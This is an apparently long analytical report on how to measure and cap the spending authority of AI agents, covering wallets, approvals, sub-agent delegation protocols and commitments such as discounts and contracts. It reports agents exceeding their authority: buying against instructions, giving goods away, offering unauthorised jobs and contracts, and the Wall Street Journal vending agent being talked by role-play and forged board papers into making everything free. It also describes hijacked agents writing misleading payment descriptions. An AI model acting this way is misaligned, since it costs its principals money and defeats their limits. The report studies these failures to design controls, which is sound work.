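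The agent with the card can spend ten times as much in one day as the agent with the wallet, and twice as much in thirty days, even though the wallet agent ranks as more powerful by balance. The wallet's daily cap limits the damage at first, but an agent that spends as fast as it can will empty the wallet on the fifth day. The card's monthly cap doesn't limit how fast the agent spends, so a hijacked agent could use the whole $10,000 in an afternoon. For an operator who would notice a problem within hours, the one-day figure is probably more useful.

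Zero balances may become common among AI agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that companies can keep their money in one place and give agents permission to spend it. If most companies do this, a count based on balances will miss nearly all of their agents' spending authority.

The bound depends on what period the card's cap covers. A thirty-day period that begins mid-month includes parts of two calendar months, so if the cap resets on the first of each month, k is 2 and the bound rises to $20,000. If the cap applies to any thirty days in a row, the bound stays at $10,000. A daily cap that resets at midnight has the same problem.

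Refills also affect how much an agent can spend. Fireblocks calls the balance a hard ceiling on what an agent can ever spend, but also advises customers to top it up on a schedule. If an automatic transfer restores the example wallet to $5,000 at the start of each week, the agent could receive four refills within thirty days. F would then be $25,000, even though the balance never exceeds $5,000, and the formula would also give $25,000. This is a little too high because the daily cap leaves only two days to spend the last refill, so the true maximum is $22,000. If a person makes each transfer by hand, every refill is a new human decision, and the agent can spend at most $5,000 before the next one.

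A cap on each payment does little to limit total spending if the agent can make any number of payments. With a cap of $1 and no other limit, an agent that makes one payment per second could empty the $5,000 wallet in under an hour and a half. InfoQ criticizes the agent wallets announced by the internet company Cloudflare on these grounds, because their controls apply to single payments and not to sequences of them. For very small purchases, Fireblocks recommends a cap of perhaps 1 USDC per payment, together with an hourly or daily cap.

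### When a person must agree

Many companies want a person to approve some payments but not all, so they set an approval threshold, the amount above which a payment needs a person's approval. Blackburn and colleagues, executives of ChainIT, which sells such a system, illustrate this with a fictional company, Acme. Its purchasing agent may pay approved suppliers of cloud services up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month.

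A $3,800 invoice from an established supplier is within these limits, so the agent can pay it without asking anyone. Later, when only $5,000 of the monthly allowance remains, two requests for $4,000 each arrive at once. ChainIT's system sets aside $4,000 for one request before it considers the other, which it then refuses because only $1,000 is left. A badly designed system might compare each request with the full $5,000 and pay out $8,000.

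The agent next proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier. Acme's finance director, Jane, has to approve this, and so does a second person, because the amount exceeds $25,000. Paying a new supplier would need human approval even for a much smaller sum, so the dollar threshold is only part of the rule. Jane and her colleague approve a hash of the exact transaction, including the account that will receive the money. If somebody changes that account, the approval no longer applies. This is stricter than Link's approval of an amount.

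Their approval covers one payment and leaves the agent's own limits unchanged. If Acme has the money, the agent's outflow bound is still $25,000 a month, which the agent could reach with five payments of $5,000. The next proposal for $50,000 will need two approvals again.

In practice, the agent may control much more than that. Suppose it makes ten proposals of $50,000 in a month, and Jane and her colleague approve nine of them after a quick glance. The company pays out $450,000 on the agent's suggestion, eighteen times what the agent could spend alone. The outflow bound excludes these payments because each was formally a human decision. But if the approvers would have agreed to almost anything, the agent's real authority is closer to Jane's limit of $100,000 per transaction than to the $5,000 threshold.

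Blackburn and colleagues accept that their system can't prevent an authorised person from being deceived about what an invoice is for, who benefits from it or whether it is genuine. The risk seems greater when the agent supplies the explanation. With Link, for example, the agent writes the description that the user reads before approving a purchase. A hijacked agent could describe a fraudulent payment as a routine one, and a user who has approved fifty honest requests may not look closely at the next.

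This makes it hard to choose a good threshold. Lowering Acme's from $5,000 to $50 would reduce what the agent can spend alone, but Jane would get many more requests and might give each one less attention. Knowing how often approvers refuse would help, although a low refusal rate could mean either that the agent's proposals are good or that nobody reads them. An operator could find out which by occasionally submitting an invoice that the approvers ought to reject.

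### What a balance hides

Two agents whose wallets each hold $5,000 can have very different spending power. An agent that holds the private key itself can send the full $5,000 to anyone in one transfer, and a wallet provider's limits don't apply. If the agent or an attacker has copied the key, the operator can't cancel it and can only try to move the money out first. With Circle, the key is divided into two parts, and signing a transfer takes both. The agent has access to neither part, and Circle can't move the money without the owner's authorisation. A $1,000 daily cap therefore limits this agent to $1,000 on the first day, compared with $5,000 for the agent that holds its own key.

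Sometimes another party can also withdraw the money. On many blockchains, a wallet can grant an allowance, which lets a particular program or address take tokens from it later. When an agent requests a USDC or EURC allowance, Circle counts the full amount against the agent's spending limits. But tightening those limits or blocking an address doesn't cancel an existing allowance, and whoever holds it can use it outside Circle's checks. A wallet with $5,000 and a cap of $100 a month could still lose the full $5,000 through an old allowance.

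A balance in less common tokens can sell for much less than its displayed value. Wallet software usually multiplies the number of tokens by the current price, but that price applies only to a small sale. Many new tokens trade through an automated pool that holds tokens and dollars and, in the simplest design, keeps the product of the two quantities constant. If a pool holds a million tokens and $1 million, the price is $1. If an agent sells it another million tokens, the number of tokens in the pool doubles, so the dollars must halve, and the agent receives $500,000 before fees. If the agent instead sells four million tokens, with a quoted value of $4 million, it receives only $800,000.

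In 2024, Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X, became the best-known example of an AI with a large balance. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer. In October, an anonymous user created a token called GOAT, inspired by the bot's posts, and people sent some of it to the bot's wallet. The bot promoted the token, its price soared, and news reports described Truth Terminal as the first AI millionaire.

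The description was misleading about both control and value. Andy Ayrey, the bot's developer, controlled the wallet, so the bot couldn't spend the money without him. The million dollars was a quoted value that would have been hard to get by selling all the tokens at once. GOAT peaked at over $1 in November 2024 and had lost more than 90 per cent of that by the following spring, and any tokens still in the wallet fell with it. Measuring the bot's power by its balance would have shown an enormous rise and then a collapse, although what the bot could do without Ayrey had hardly changed.

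The bot plausibly had influence over Ayrey and its own followers, and the tokens were plausibly evidence of this. That influence may even have been the more important kind of power. But the balance would be a poor measure of it, because the price of GOAT also depended on speculators who had no particular interest in the bot's goals.

### What payment logs leave out

Payment logs are good evidence of what an agent paid, but often not of what it had permission to do. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a report on a banking conference in November, notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

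In an example from Fortune, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer records an order from the user's account, the payment service records the charge, and the AI provider records the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The restriction on this task never left the AI provider's system, and the retailer may have accepted an access token, a digital pass that lets software use an account, which the user approved weeks earlier for purchases in general.

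Extra detail in the log helps only if it comes from a reliable source. A business that uses Stripe's cards can attach an order number to a card and later match each charge to the order. With Link, the log can include a description of the purchase, but the agent writes it. A blockchain entry is permanent and public, but x402 payments for a permitted report and a forbidden one can look identical if the price and seller are the same.

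Logs of completed payments also leave out unused authority. Declined attempts would reveal a little of it, since they show where an agent hit a limit. Link records denied requests, but a blockchain has no entry for a payment that the wallet blocked before signing.

Fortune describes a remedy in which the AI provider turns the user's request into specific limits, has the user approve them, and signs a record that the retailer and payment service can check before they act. AP2's mandates do part of this. In the United States, a bill introduced by Senator Mark Warner in July 2026 would generally require agents of this kind to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but wouldn't expressly require evidence linking different companies' records.

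The gap affects who pays when something goes wrong. A New York enforcement attorney at the November conference said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. To apply that rule to the shirt, somebody would have to prove what the instructions were. The company with that record is the AI provider, which would have to pay if its software had exceeded them.

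## Adding up authority over many payments, accounts and sub-agents

The outflow bound covers a single account. A company may run dozens of agents. Some may have several cards or wallets, and some may enlist other agents, called sub-agents, for part of a task. For safety, the company needs to know the most that all these agents could spend together.

A cap on each payment doesn't set a total, even for a single account, because it leaves the number of payments open. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK*, a survey of how AI agents pay one another over blockchains, that systems authorise transactions one at a time, so a series of valid payments can exceed what the principal meant to allow. The same can happen when several agents each stay within their own limits.

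This seems slightly too broad, because the survey also lists designs that check rate limits and cumulative spending before a payment goes through. The gap comes from the rules a system uses and isn't inherent in blockchain payments. But Zhang and colleagues are right that a permission granted in advance can become outdated. A user who agrees to many small payments may never have considered the total. Zhang and colleagues recommend that systems take account of how much an agent has already spent, how often it pays and whom it pays, and tighten its permissions if its behaviour changes.

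Cloudflare's planned wallets, whose single-payment controls InfoQ criticised, rely on the software above them to track how payments add up. But the design partly solves this problem by separating the owner's main wallet from "virtual wallets" for agents. 爱范儿's *AI终于能自己花钱了，曾让半个互联网崩溃的公司，给Agent做了个支付宝* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, points out that an agent with $10 in its virtual wallet can lose at most $10. The balance therefore caps the agent's total losses, at least until someone refills the wallet. The cap covers only one wallet, so an owner who puts $10 in each of thirty wallets has $300 at risk.

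It is too early to judge how well this works. When Cloudflare announced the wallets in August 2026, users could only reserve a name. By the end of September, its related tool for charging agents was in a closed beta for eligible buyers and sellers in the United States, according to *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

### Which agents to count together

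For a group of agents that draw on the same money, the calculation is

Group outflow bound = min(F, C, B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ)

F is the money available to the whole group in the chosen period, including credit. C is any cap on the group's combined spending in that period, and B₁ to Bₙ are the outflow bounds of the individual agents.

Suppose ten agents have cards with a limit of $2,000 a month, and all the cards draw on one account that holds $12,000. The individual bounds add up to $20,000, but the agents can't spend more than the $12,000 in the account. A company-wide cap of $5,000 would lower the group's bound to $5,000. If each agent had its own wallet holding $2,000, and no combined cap applied, the group's bound would be $20,000. In all three cases, a list of the company's agents by spending authority would show ten entries of $2,000.

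Whether to use the individual or the group figure depends on what might go wrong. If an attacker takes over one agent, the company could lose $2,000. If all ten agents run on the same model and share a flaw, or all read the same malicious document, the group figure applies. Agents under one principal often share a model or inputs, so grouping them by principal is a sensible default.

Grouping by principal also fits how responsibility works. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* describes chains in which an institution delegates to an agent that relies in turn on other agents, data providers and wallet operators, and argues that the key question is whether every economically important step stayed within the principal's mandate. But this grouping can be too narrow. A flaw in a popular model might affect agents belonging to thousands of principals, none of whom could see the combined total in their own accounts.

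A total of past spending by a group of agents should leave out transfers within the group. If a parent agent pays $50 to a sub-agent, which then pays $50 to a data supplier, the logs contain $100 of payments but only $50 has left the company.

### When each sub-agent gets its own ceiling

An agent that passes work to sub-agents usually has to pass on some spending authority too. In the Agent Identity Protocol (Prakash, *AIP*, 2026), a signed digital permit called a token carries this authority.

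The person's system creates a token that lists the main agent's permissions, its budget, how many times it may pass authority on, and when the token expires. To enlist a sub-agent, the main agent extends the token with a signed block containing the sub-agent's identity, the purpose and narrower permissions. A service that receives the token checks all the signatures and rejects any block that adds permissions or raises the budget. After finishing the work, the sub-agent can add a final block with the cost.

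In one of Prakash's examples, the main agent has a budget of $5.00 and gives a research agent 50 cents. The research agent gives a temporary helper 10 cents, and the helper reports that it spent 3 cents. The budgets in the token are ceilings, so they stay the same after the helper spends money. When a service checks the token, it confirms that the declared budget isn't negative, but it doesn't check what the agents have already spent. Prakash leaves that second check to the runtime, the software that runs the agents.

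The runtime can't safely rely on the final blocks for this, because they are optional and, by default, the agent that did the work reports its own costs. Its signature proves who made the report but not that the figure is right. The agent that delegated the work, or an outside party, can check the result and add its own signature, but the protocol doesn't require this.

Suppose a parent agent with a $100 budget gives ten sub-agents a ceiling of $50 each. Every token is valid, because $50 is less than $100. But together the sub-agents can spend $500, and the parent may still have its own $100. Even the $500 figure assumes that something outside the tokens stops each sub-agent at $50. If each sub-agent then gave ten more agents a $50 ceiling, the new tokens would add another $5,000.

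The amount at risk could be much lower than this. If the account behind the agents holds $300, they can spend at most $300. If the runtime counts every payment toward a shared $100 limit, they can spend only $100 in total.

In Prakash's tests, the protocol rejected all 600 attempts in six categories of attack, including forged tokens and the use of tools outside an agent's permissions. It also rejected all 100 attempts to widen a sub-agent's authority, for example by raising its budget. This is good evidence that a sub-agent can't get a higher ceiling than its parent, but the tests didn't check whether ten sub-agents together would stay below that ceiling.

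### When the parent's budget shrinks

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol, which adds up spending across an agent and its sub-agents. Each agent has a spending policy, and a policy engine approves its payments or refers them to the human owner. The owner must also sign the policy of every new sub-agent. The engine accepts that policy only if it can reserve the sub-agent's limit from what remains of the parent's budget. When the sub-agent pays for something, the engine debits both budgets.

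If the parent has a $100 budget, the first sub-agent reserves $50 and the second reserves the other $50, so the engine refuses the remaining eight. The parent could instead have ten sub-agents with $10 each. In either case, the parent and its sub-agents can spend $100 in total. If a sub-agent with $50 spends $20, it has $30 left, and the parent's record also shows the $20. The payment presumably comes out of the original reservation, because otherwise the parent's budget would fall twice for the same $20.

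The table compares the two protocols with a third option, in which sub-agents have overlapping ceilings but share one running total.

| | Separate ceilings (AIP alone) | Ceilings with a shared total | Reservations (AESP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents that can have a $50 limit | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Most that one sub-agent can spend | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Most that the sub-agents can spend together | $500 | $100 | $100 |
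| Money that one sub-agent doesn't need | Doesn't affect the others | Others can use it | Stays reserved |

A shared total is more flexible than reservations, but two busy sub-agents could use up the $100 before the others have bought anything. Reservations guarantee each sub-agent its share but leave some money unused. Both limit the total equally well.

Like ChainIT's system, AESP reserves the money for one request before it considers the next. Once the engine has signed a payment, AESP keeps counting the money as spent even if the payment hasn't appeared on the blockchain, because the agent could still submit it. This may overstate past spending, but it is the right choice for measuring how much money could still go out.

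The protocol caps cumulative spending over several periods. In the policy that Wang plans to use for testing, an agent may spend up to 100 units per payment, 500 per day, 2,000 per week and 5,000 per month. The weekly cap matters because the daily cap alone would allow 3,500 a week.

The total has some gaps, however. AESP keeps a separate limit for each asset on each blockchain and doesn't convert between them, so an agent with a $100 limit for each of two dollar stablecoins can spend $200. When an agent has several policies, AESP applies the most permissive one that matches the payment. The guarantee also covers only one top-level agent and its sub-agents, so an owner who creates a second top-level agent with its own $100 budget has to add the two budgets together.

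All of this depends on the agent having no way to sign payments except through the policy engine. Wang states this assumption and acknowledges that freezing an agent doesn't cancel payments it has already signed or allowances it has already granted. Wang has published software and an evaluation plan, but no results yet. Only about 50 of the 1,000 unauthorised requests in the planned test are sequences of payments that look acceptable individually, so the test may provide relatively little evidence about the problem described in Zhang and colleagues' survey.

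### A budget with several units

Agents can use up other resources besides money. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a delegation budget with six ceilings. Software outside the agent enforces them during each session. The last column of the table below gives a natural unit for each ceiling.

| Ceiling | What it limits | Natural unit |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation depth | How far authority can pass from agent to agent | Number of steps |
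| Cumulative blast radius | The potential damage from the resources used so far | Score |
| Irreversible effects | Actions that nobody can undo | Number of actions |
| Sensitivity class | How confidential the data may be | Category |
| Cross-domain composition | Combining actions from separate areas | Permitted combinations |
| Compute cost | Use of computing resources | Money |

Only compute has an obvious price. Muruaga scores the blast radius of a resource from 0 to 1, giving 40 per cent of the weight to how many people or systems it affects, 40 per cent to how hard the damage is to reverse, and 20 per cent to the sensitivity of the data. In one illustration, sending an external email scores 0.78 and changing a calendar entry scores 0.14. Both cost practically nothing, so a spending cap would not distinguish between them.

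None of the six ceilings limits the total amount paid to other people. A transfer can count against a limit on the number of actions, and in one of Muruaga's tests the system blocks a third transfer because the budget allows only two. But a $5 transfer and a $5,000 transfer count the same, so a purchasing agent would also need a cap on the total amount of money it transfers.

As in AESP, a sub-agent doesn't start with a fresh allowance. Suppose the parent has a blast-radius ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.2 of it. The remaining 0.8 is enough for an external email but not for the production database, which scores 0.88. Under Muruaga's default setting, the sub-agent's ceiling is 70 per cent of the parent's, or 0.7. It also inherits the 0.2 already used, which leaves 0.5. The sub-agent can edit a shared team document, which scores 0.40, but can't send the email.

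Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from one agent to the next in a chain. The proof compares each agent with its parent but doesn't add up the authority of sub-agents that share a parent. Ten sub-agents that start at the same moment could therefore each have 0.5 left, even if their parent had only 0.8. An implementation can prevent this by charging all ten to the same counter, but the theorem doesn't require it.

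The experiments support keeping a record of past actions instead of judging each action alone. Muruaga simulated a compromised model by inserting an attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one. Between 75 and 100 per cent of the attempts to send out data or money succeeded without the system, depending on the setting, and none succeeded with it. This was mainly because the system blocks prohibited combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending something outside.

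This also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approvals. In a different benchmark, 60 per cent of attacks that aimed at direct harm still succeeded, because they needed only one action that the agent had permission to take. The record also covers one session at a time, so tracking a monthly spending total would require a record that carries over between sessions.

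### When the total is right but the payments are wrong

Even an accurate total doesn't show how much of the money could go to the wrong people. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for an agent that makes a batch of payments on a principal's behalf.

In the paper's example, an agent has to make one payment of 12 units and three of 4 units. Before leaving the agent unattended, the principal approves an original recipient and one alternative for each payment, and allows at most one change of recipient. A later decision changes the recipient of the 12-unit payment. The payments fall due before the payment system can verify that decision, and an attacker controls the agent.

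One way to limit the damage is to cap the total amount that can go to alternative recipients. The cap has to be at least 12 units, or the legitimate change would fail. But a cap of 12 would also let all three smaller payments go to alternative recipients. In the worst case, all 24 units go to the wrong recipients: 12 to the original recipient and 4 to each of three alternatives.

The other way is to allow only one payment to an alternative recipient, whatever its size. At most 16 units (12 plus 4) can then go wrong. The agent can spend 24 units in total under either rule, so a monetary count would be the same for both.

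For batches in which a change of recipient leaves the amount the same, the general result is

Worst case with an amount cap = H + K

Worst case with a limit on the number of changes = H + S

If the principal allows up to q changes, H is the sum of the q largest payments. K is the largest sum of remaining payments that doesn't exceed H, and S is the sum of the q largest remaining payments, or of all of them if there are fewer than q. In the example, H is 12, K is 12 and S is 4. The two rules give the same result if all the payments are equal, or if the principal allows changes to at least half of them.

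Zheng and colleagues prove that no rule can do better than the limit on the number of changes without blocking some legitimate plan. This holds only if the principal has approved every plan with up to q changes, the system can't tell in time which plan is current, and all the payments go through one trusted system that counts them correctly. If the system can verify the plan before paying, it can avoid the wrong payments. The bound doesn't account for refunds and recoveries, so it isn't an estimate of the final loss.

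The improvement in their tests was modest. They built batches of 16 to 64 payments from IBM's simulated transaction data and allowed changes to a quarter of the payments. Limiting the number of changes reduced the combined worst-case loss by 16 to 17 per cent compared with the tightest workable amount cap. The reduction was 10 to 13 per cent with amounts from a second set of payment scenarios, but only 2.7 per cent with those scenarios in their original form. They also ran one batch of eight payments through MetaMask's delegation software on a local test system. Both rules allowed all 37 legitimate plans to be completed, and the limit on changes reduced the worst-case loss by 13.7 per cent.

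The researchers constructed the alternative recipients and the permitted changes themselves, so the results don't show how much a real business would save. An ordinary limit on the number of changes, correctly set up, would work just as well as their system. The more useful lesson is probably that a monetary cap is sometimes a poor way to limit even financial losses.

### What a sound total needs

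An accurate total for a group of agents needs a shared ledger of every payment and every outstanding commitment to pay. If a company's agents use a card from one provider and a stablecoin wallet from another, each provider can enforce only its own limit. Someone has to combine the records, convert them to one currency and leave out internal transfers. To enforce a combined limit, the ledger also has to reserve money before each payment goes through, because a ledger that receives the figures at the end of the day can show an overspend only after it has happened.

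The limits have to be cumulative and stay in force when the agent's credentials change. Zheng and colleagues point out that all the credentials still valid for a batch must draw on the same record, so that issuing a new one doesn't restore an allowance the agent has already used. They also note that Google's AP2, as of November 2026, specifies cumulative budgets and a maximum number of uses for a mandate. This improves on checking each payment separately, but a budget for one mandate doesn't cover everything the agent does.

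The hardest requirement may be knowing which accounts belong together. A company can keep a register of its agents, but the total will be too low if an employee forgets to add a card from last year's trial. The protocols can help. Prakash's tokens record the chain of delegation back to the person or system that started it, and AESP gives every agent a certificate signed by its owner.

An owner might have an accurate total of what their agents spent that a bank or regulator can't check without the owner's cooperation. AESP, for example, can use a new blockchain address for every transaction to protect the owner's privacy. Until the money returns to the owner's main wallet, someone who sees only the addresses can't tell that they belong to the same owner. The owner can still reconstruct what each agent paid from encrypted records that AESP keeps.

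## Value an agent can commit without holding it

The outflow bound covers only payments, so it excludes losses that involve no payment. A shop's agent can sell a $500 item for nothing, an agent with an email account can promise a supplier $20,000, and an agent with stock market access can buy shares that its principal can't pay for. The agent needs no balance to do any of this. These abilities also give it something to offer people whose help it wants, so they add to its power as well as to its principal's possible losses.

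### Setting prices and granting refunds

In the spring of 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes this first phase of the company's experiment with Andon Labs, an AI safety firm. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could research products, contact wholesalers, talk to customers on Slack and change the prices at the checkout. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

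Claudius lost much of its money by selling too cheaply. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It then bought many cubes to sell for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net value. Customers also persuaded it to issue discount codes and lower prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

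Payment records would have given little warning of this, because they would show the cubes as an ordinary purchase of stock and each sale at a loss as money coming in.

Anthropic's December 2025 report on phase two of *Project Vend* describes a better-run business with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and extra machines in New York and London. Anthropic still gave Claudius no payment interface, so that it would always check with a person before buying anything. Its outflow bound was therefore zero, but it could set prices, offer discounts and create links through which customers paid the shop.

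Anthropic also added a manager, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash, partly to curb the discounts and free items. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the full price of an item when a discount might have given up only part of it. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many.

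The fall in discounts therefore probably overstates how much the manager saved. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash, and notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A rule that made Claudius research costs and delivery times before quoting a price seems to have helped more. To cap this kind of loss, an operator would need to count discounts, free items, refunds and credits in one running total, because an agent that can't give money away in one form may do so in another.

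An agent can also sell things it doesn't have. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes an office vending machine whose agent declared a happy hour in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and offered a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. The agent estimated that the happy-hour orders had brought in $40 and would cost about $493,345 to fulfil. That was nearly 500 times its account balance of about $1,001. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders. Andon Labs was presumably never going to buy the truck, so the estimate measures what the agent had promised, not what anyone was likely to lose.

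### The vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*

Anthropic then let outsiders attack the set-ups from both phases. Joanna Stern's *Wall Street Journal* article *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) covers three weeks in the newspaper's office. Claudius started with $1,000. Stern had to approve every purchase in the first version, but in the second Claudius could place orders of up to $80 each on its own.

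The first version of Claudius at first refused to stock PlayStations, cigarettes or underwear. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced a two-hour giveaway of everything in the machine. A colleague cited an invented company rule and demanded that Claudius stop charging, and Claudius cut all prices to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The article's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

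Claudius bought the PlayStation when it still needed a person's approval for every purchase, so it did not get round the $80 cap. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* could suggest otherwise, because it mentions the cap just before the console.

The second version had the cap, a newer model and Seymour Cash as manager, and for a while it refused to cut prices. Long then produced forged board papers purporting to suspend Cash's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Cash first told Claudius to demand proof but later accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything was free again.

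The cap couldn't prevent this because it applied to what Claudius paid suppliers, and the loss came from what it charged customers. With $1,000, an agent can place twelve orders of $80, spend $960 and give away all the stock without any order exceeding the cap. Even a cap on total purchases wouldn't cover stock already in the machine, refunds of earlier sales or promises of goods the agent hasn't bought yet. A minimum checkout price that Claudius couldn't change would have helped.

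Other agents may be harder to fool. In the Greek newspaper To Vima's version of the story, Anthropic's Logan Graham says the model had fewer guardrails than the models the company gives its users. Anthropic and Andon Labs also thought Claudius might have lost track of its rules as its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, filled up. A more resistant model would make the loss less likely, but an agent with control of the prices could still give away just as much.

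An agent can also trade goods for services without spending money. PYMNTS reported that at a San Francisco shop run by another Andon Labs agent, a customer offered to make a YouTube video about the shop in return for a discount, and the agent negotiated a deal that gave the customer a free sweatshirt. The agent had in effect bought advertising, but the purchase would not appear in the shop's payment log.

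### Signing contracts

During phase two of Project Vend, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in all. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and the shop would pay the difference if they cost more than $0.65 a pound. If they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop the difference.

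Signing would have cost nothing and left the shop's balance unchanged, but the shop would have owed $400 for every $1 rise in the price. At $0.80, the top of the range Cash found, it would have owed $60. At $2 it would have owed $540, more than twice the contract's nominal value, and the terms set no maximum. Another staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and Cash cancelled the plan.

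After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius also offered that employee a job as the shop's security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Somebody had to remind it that it had no authority to hire people. A full-time guard at that rate would have cost $400 a week, and the first payment would have come only after the guard had done some work.

Ordinary service contracts have the same effect on a smaller scale. The San Francisco agent signed the shop up for rubbish collection, a security system and internet access. If such a contract runs for a year at $50 a month, the principal owes $600, but the first payment is only $50.

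An agent may also commit its principal under a limit that no longer applies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an invented example in which a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers when it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit while the agent is negotiating, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. The company then has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process to undo the deal. The remedy is for the agent to seek confirmation just before it commits, or for the marketplace to allow a cooling-off period.

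### When an agent's promise binds its principal

Whether a principal must honour such a promise depends partly on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal has asked and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the task to require. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of an agent who has to send a document by overnight mail. If the principal hasn't named a courier, the agent has implied authority to choose one.

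An agent has apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct lead another party to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which uses the term "ostensible authority", notes that the principal need never have expressly granted it.

Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to order no more than $5,000 of goods at a time, but lets it use the purchasing department's email address and has paid for several of its $20,000 orders in the past. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit may be able to hold the company to another $20,000 order, because the agent appeared to have the authority to place it. Even if the agent had no such apparent authority, the company might have to pay if it learned the facts and kept the goods. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) explains that this is ratification, which treats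 an unauthorised act as if the principal had authorised it from the start.

The outsider's belief has to be reasonable, which probably protects principals from the most absurd promises. A customer who ordered a Cybertruck for $1 from an office vending machine would have trouble convincing a court that the offer looked genuine. A 30 per cent discount is much more believable, so an agent could plausibly bind its principal to more value by making many modest concessions than by making a single ridiculous offer.

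These rules assume the agent is a person or an organisation. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that an AI system can't legally be an agent under common law, although some scholars would treat it as a "constructive agent". Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt cites, thinks agency law stops being useful in the cases where AI is most problematic, because a principal isn't liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority.

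In the United States, legislation makes the agent's legal status less important. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. In *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), Baker McKenzie considers the Act's definition broad enough to include modern AI agents. The Future of Privacy Forum reaches a similar conclusion in *From Chatbot to Checkout* about consumer purchases under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted.

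That leaves courts to decide when an agent's action counts as its user's. Baker McKenzie expects them to consider which permissions and credentials a company gave the agent and how it presented the agent's authority to others. In *Agentic AI Part II*, Frankfurt Kurnit likewise expects the answer for a consumer's shopping agent to depend on the authority the consumer delegated and the authority the consumer's set-up made the agent appear to have. Lawyers in 2026 therefore seem ready to apply actual and apparent authority even if the software isn't legally an agent, though they have few court decisions to go on.

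In the best-known decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal awarded damages to a customer after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to give accurate information, and didn't rule on apparent authority.

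Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that courts should apply apparent authority to customer service chatbots, because customers can't tell which promises a business has authorised. In one example, taken from a February 2026 social media post, a customer spent an hour persuading a small British company's chatbot to offer an 80 per cent discount, then placed an order for more than £8,000. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa's argument seems right for a customer who asks a simple question and trusts the answer. It is weaker here, because the customer had to work for an hour to get the offer and the checkout had refused the discount code.

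### Who pays when an agent oversteps

A human agent who exceeds a spending limit may have to pay the excess. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent with authority to spend $100 on postage spends $150 and owes the principal the extra $50. Software can't own property or owe money under US law, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains, so a user, a developer, a platform or some other legal person has to cover the $50.

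If an agent causes a loss, the company that deployed it will usually find it hard to shift that loss to an outsider by blaming the software. A California law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable and how much others were at fault.

Wagman points out that no rule settles how a user and an AI provider should divide the loss when an agent stays within its spending authority but departs from what the user wanted. One of Wagman's suggestions is to charge the loss to the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The card industry did something similar when it made businesses without chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards.

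Better evidence of authority would prevent some of these disputes. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a system that lets an outsider automatically check whether a principal has authorised an agent, and under what conditions. A supplier who could see a $5,000 limit would have little excuse for accepting a $20,000 order. Without such a check, a limit known only to the company is a poor guide to what the company might owe.

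### Borrowing

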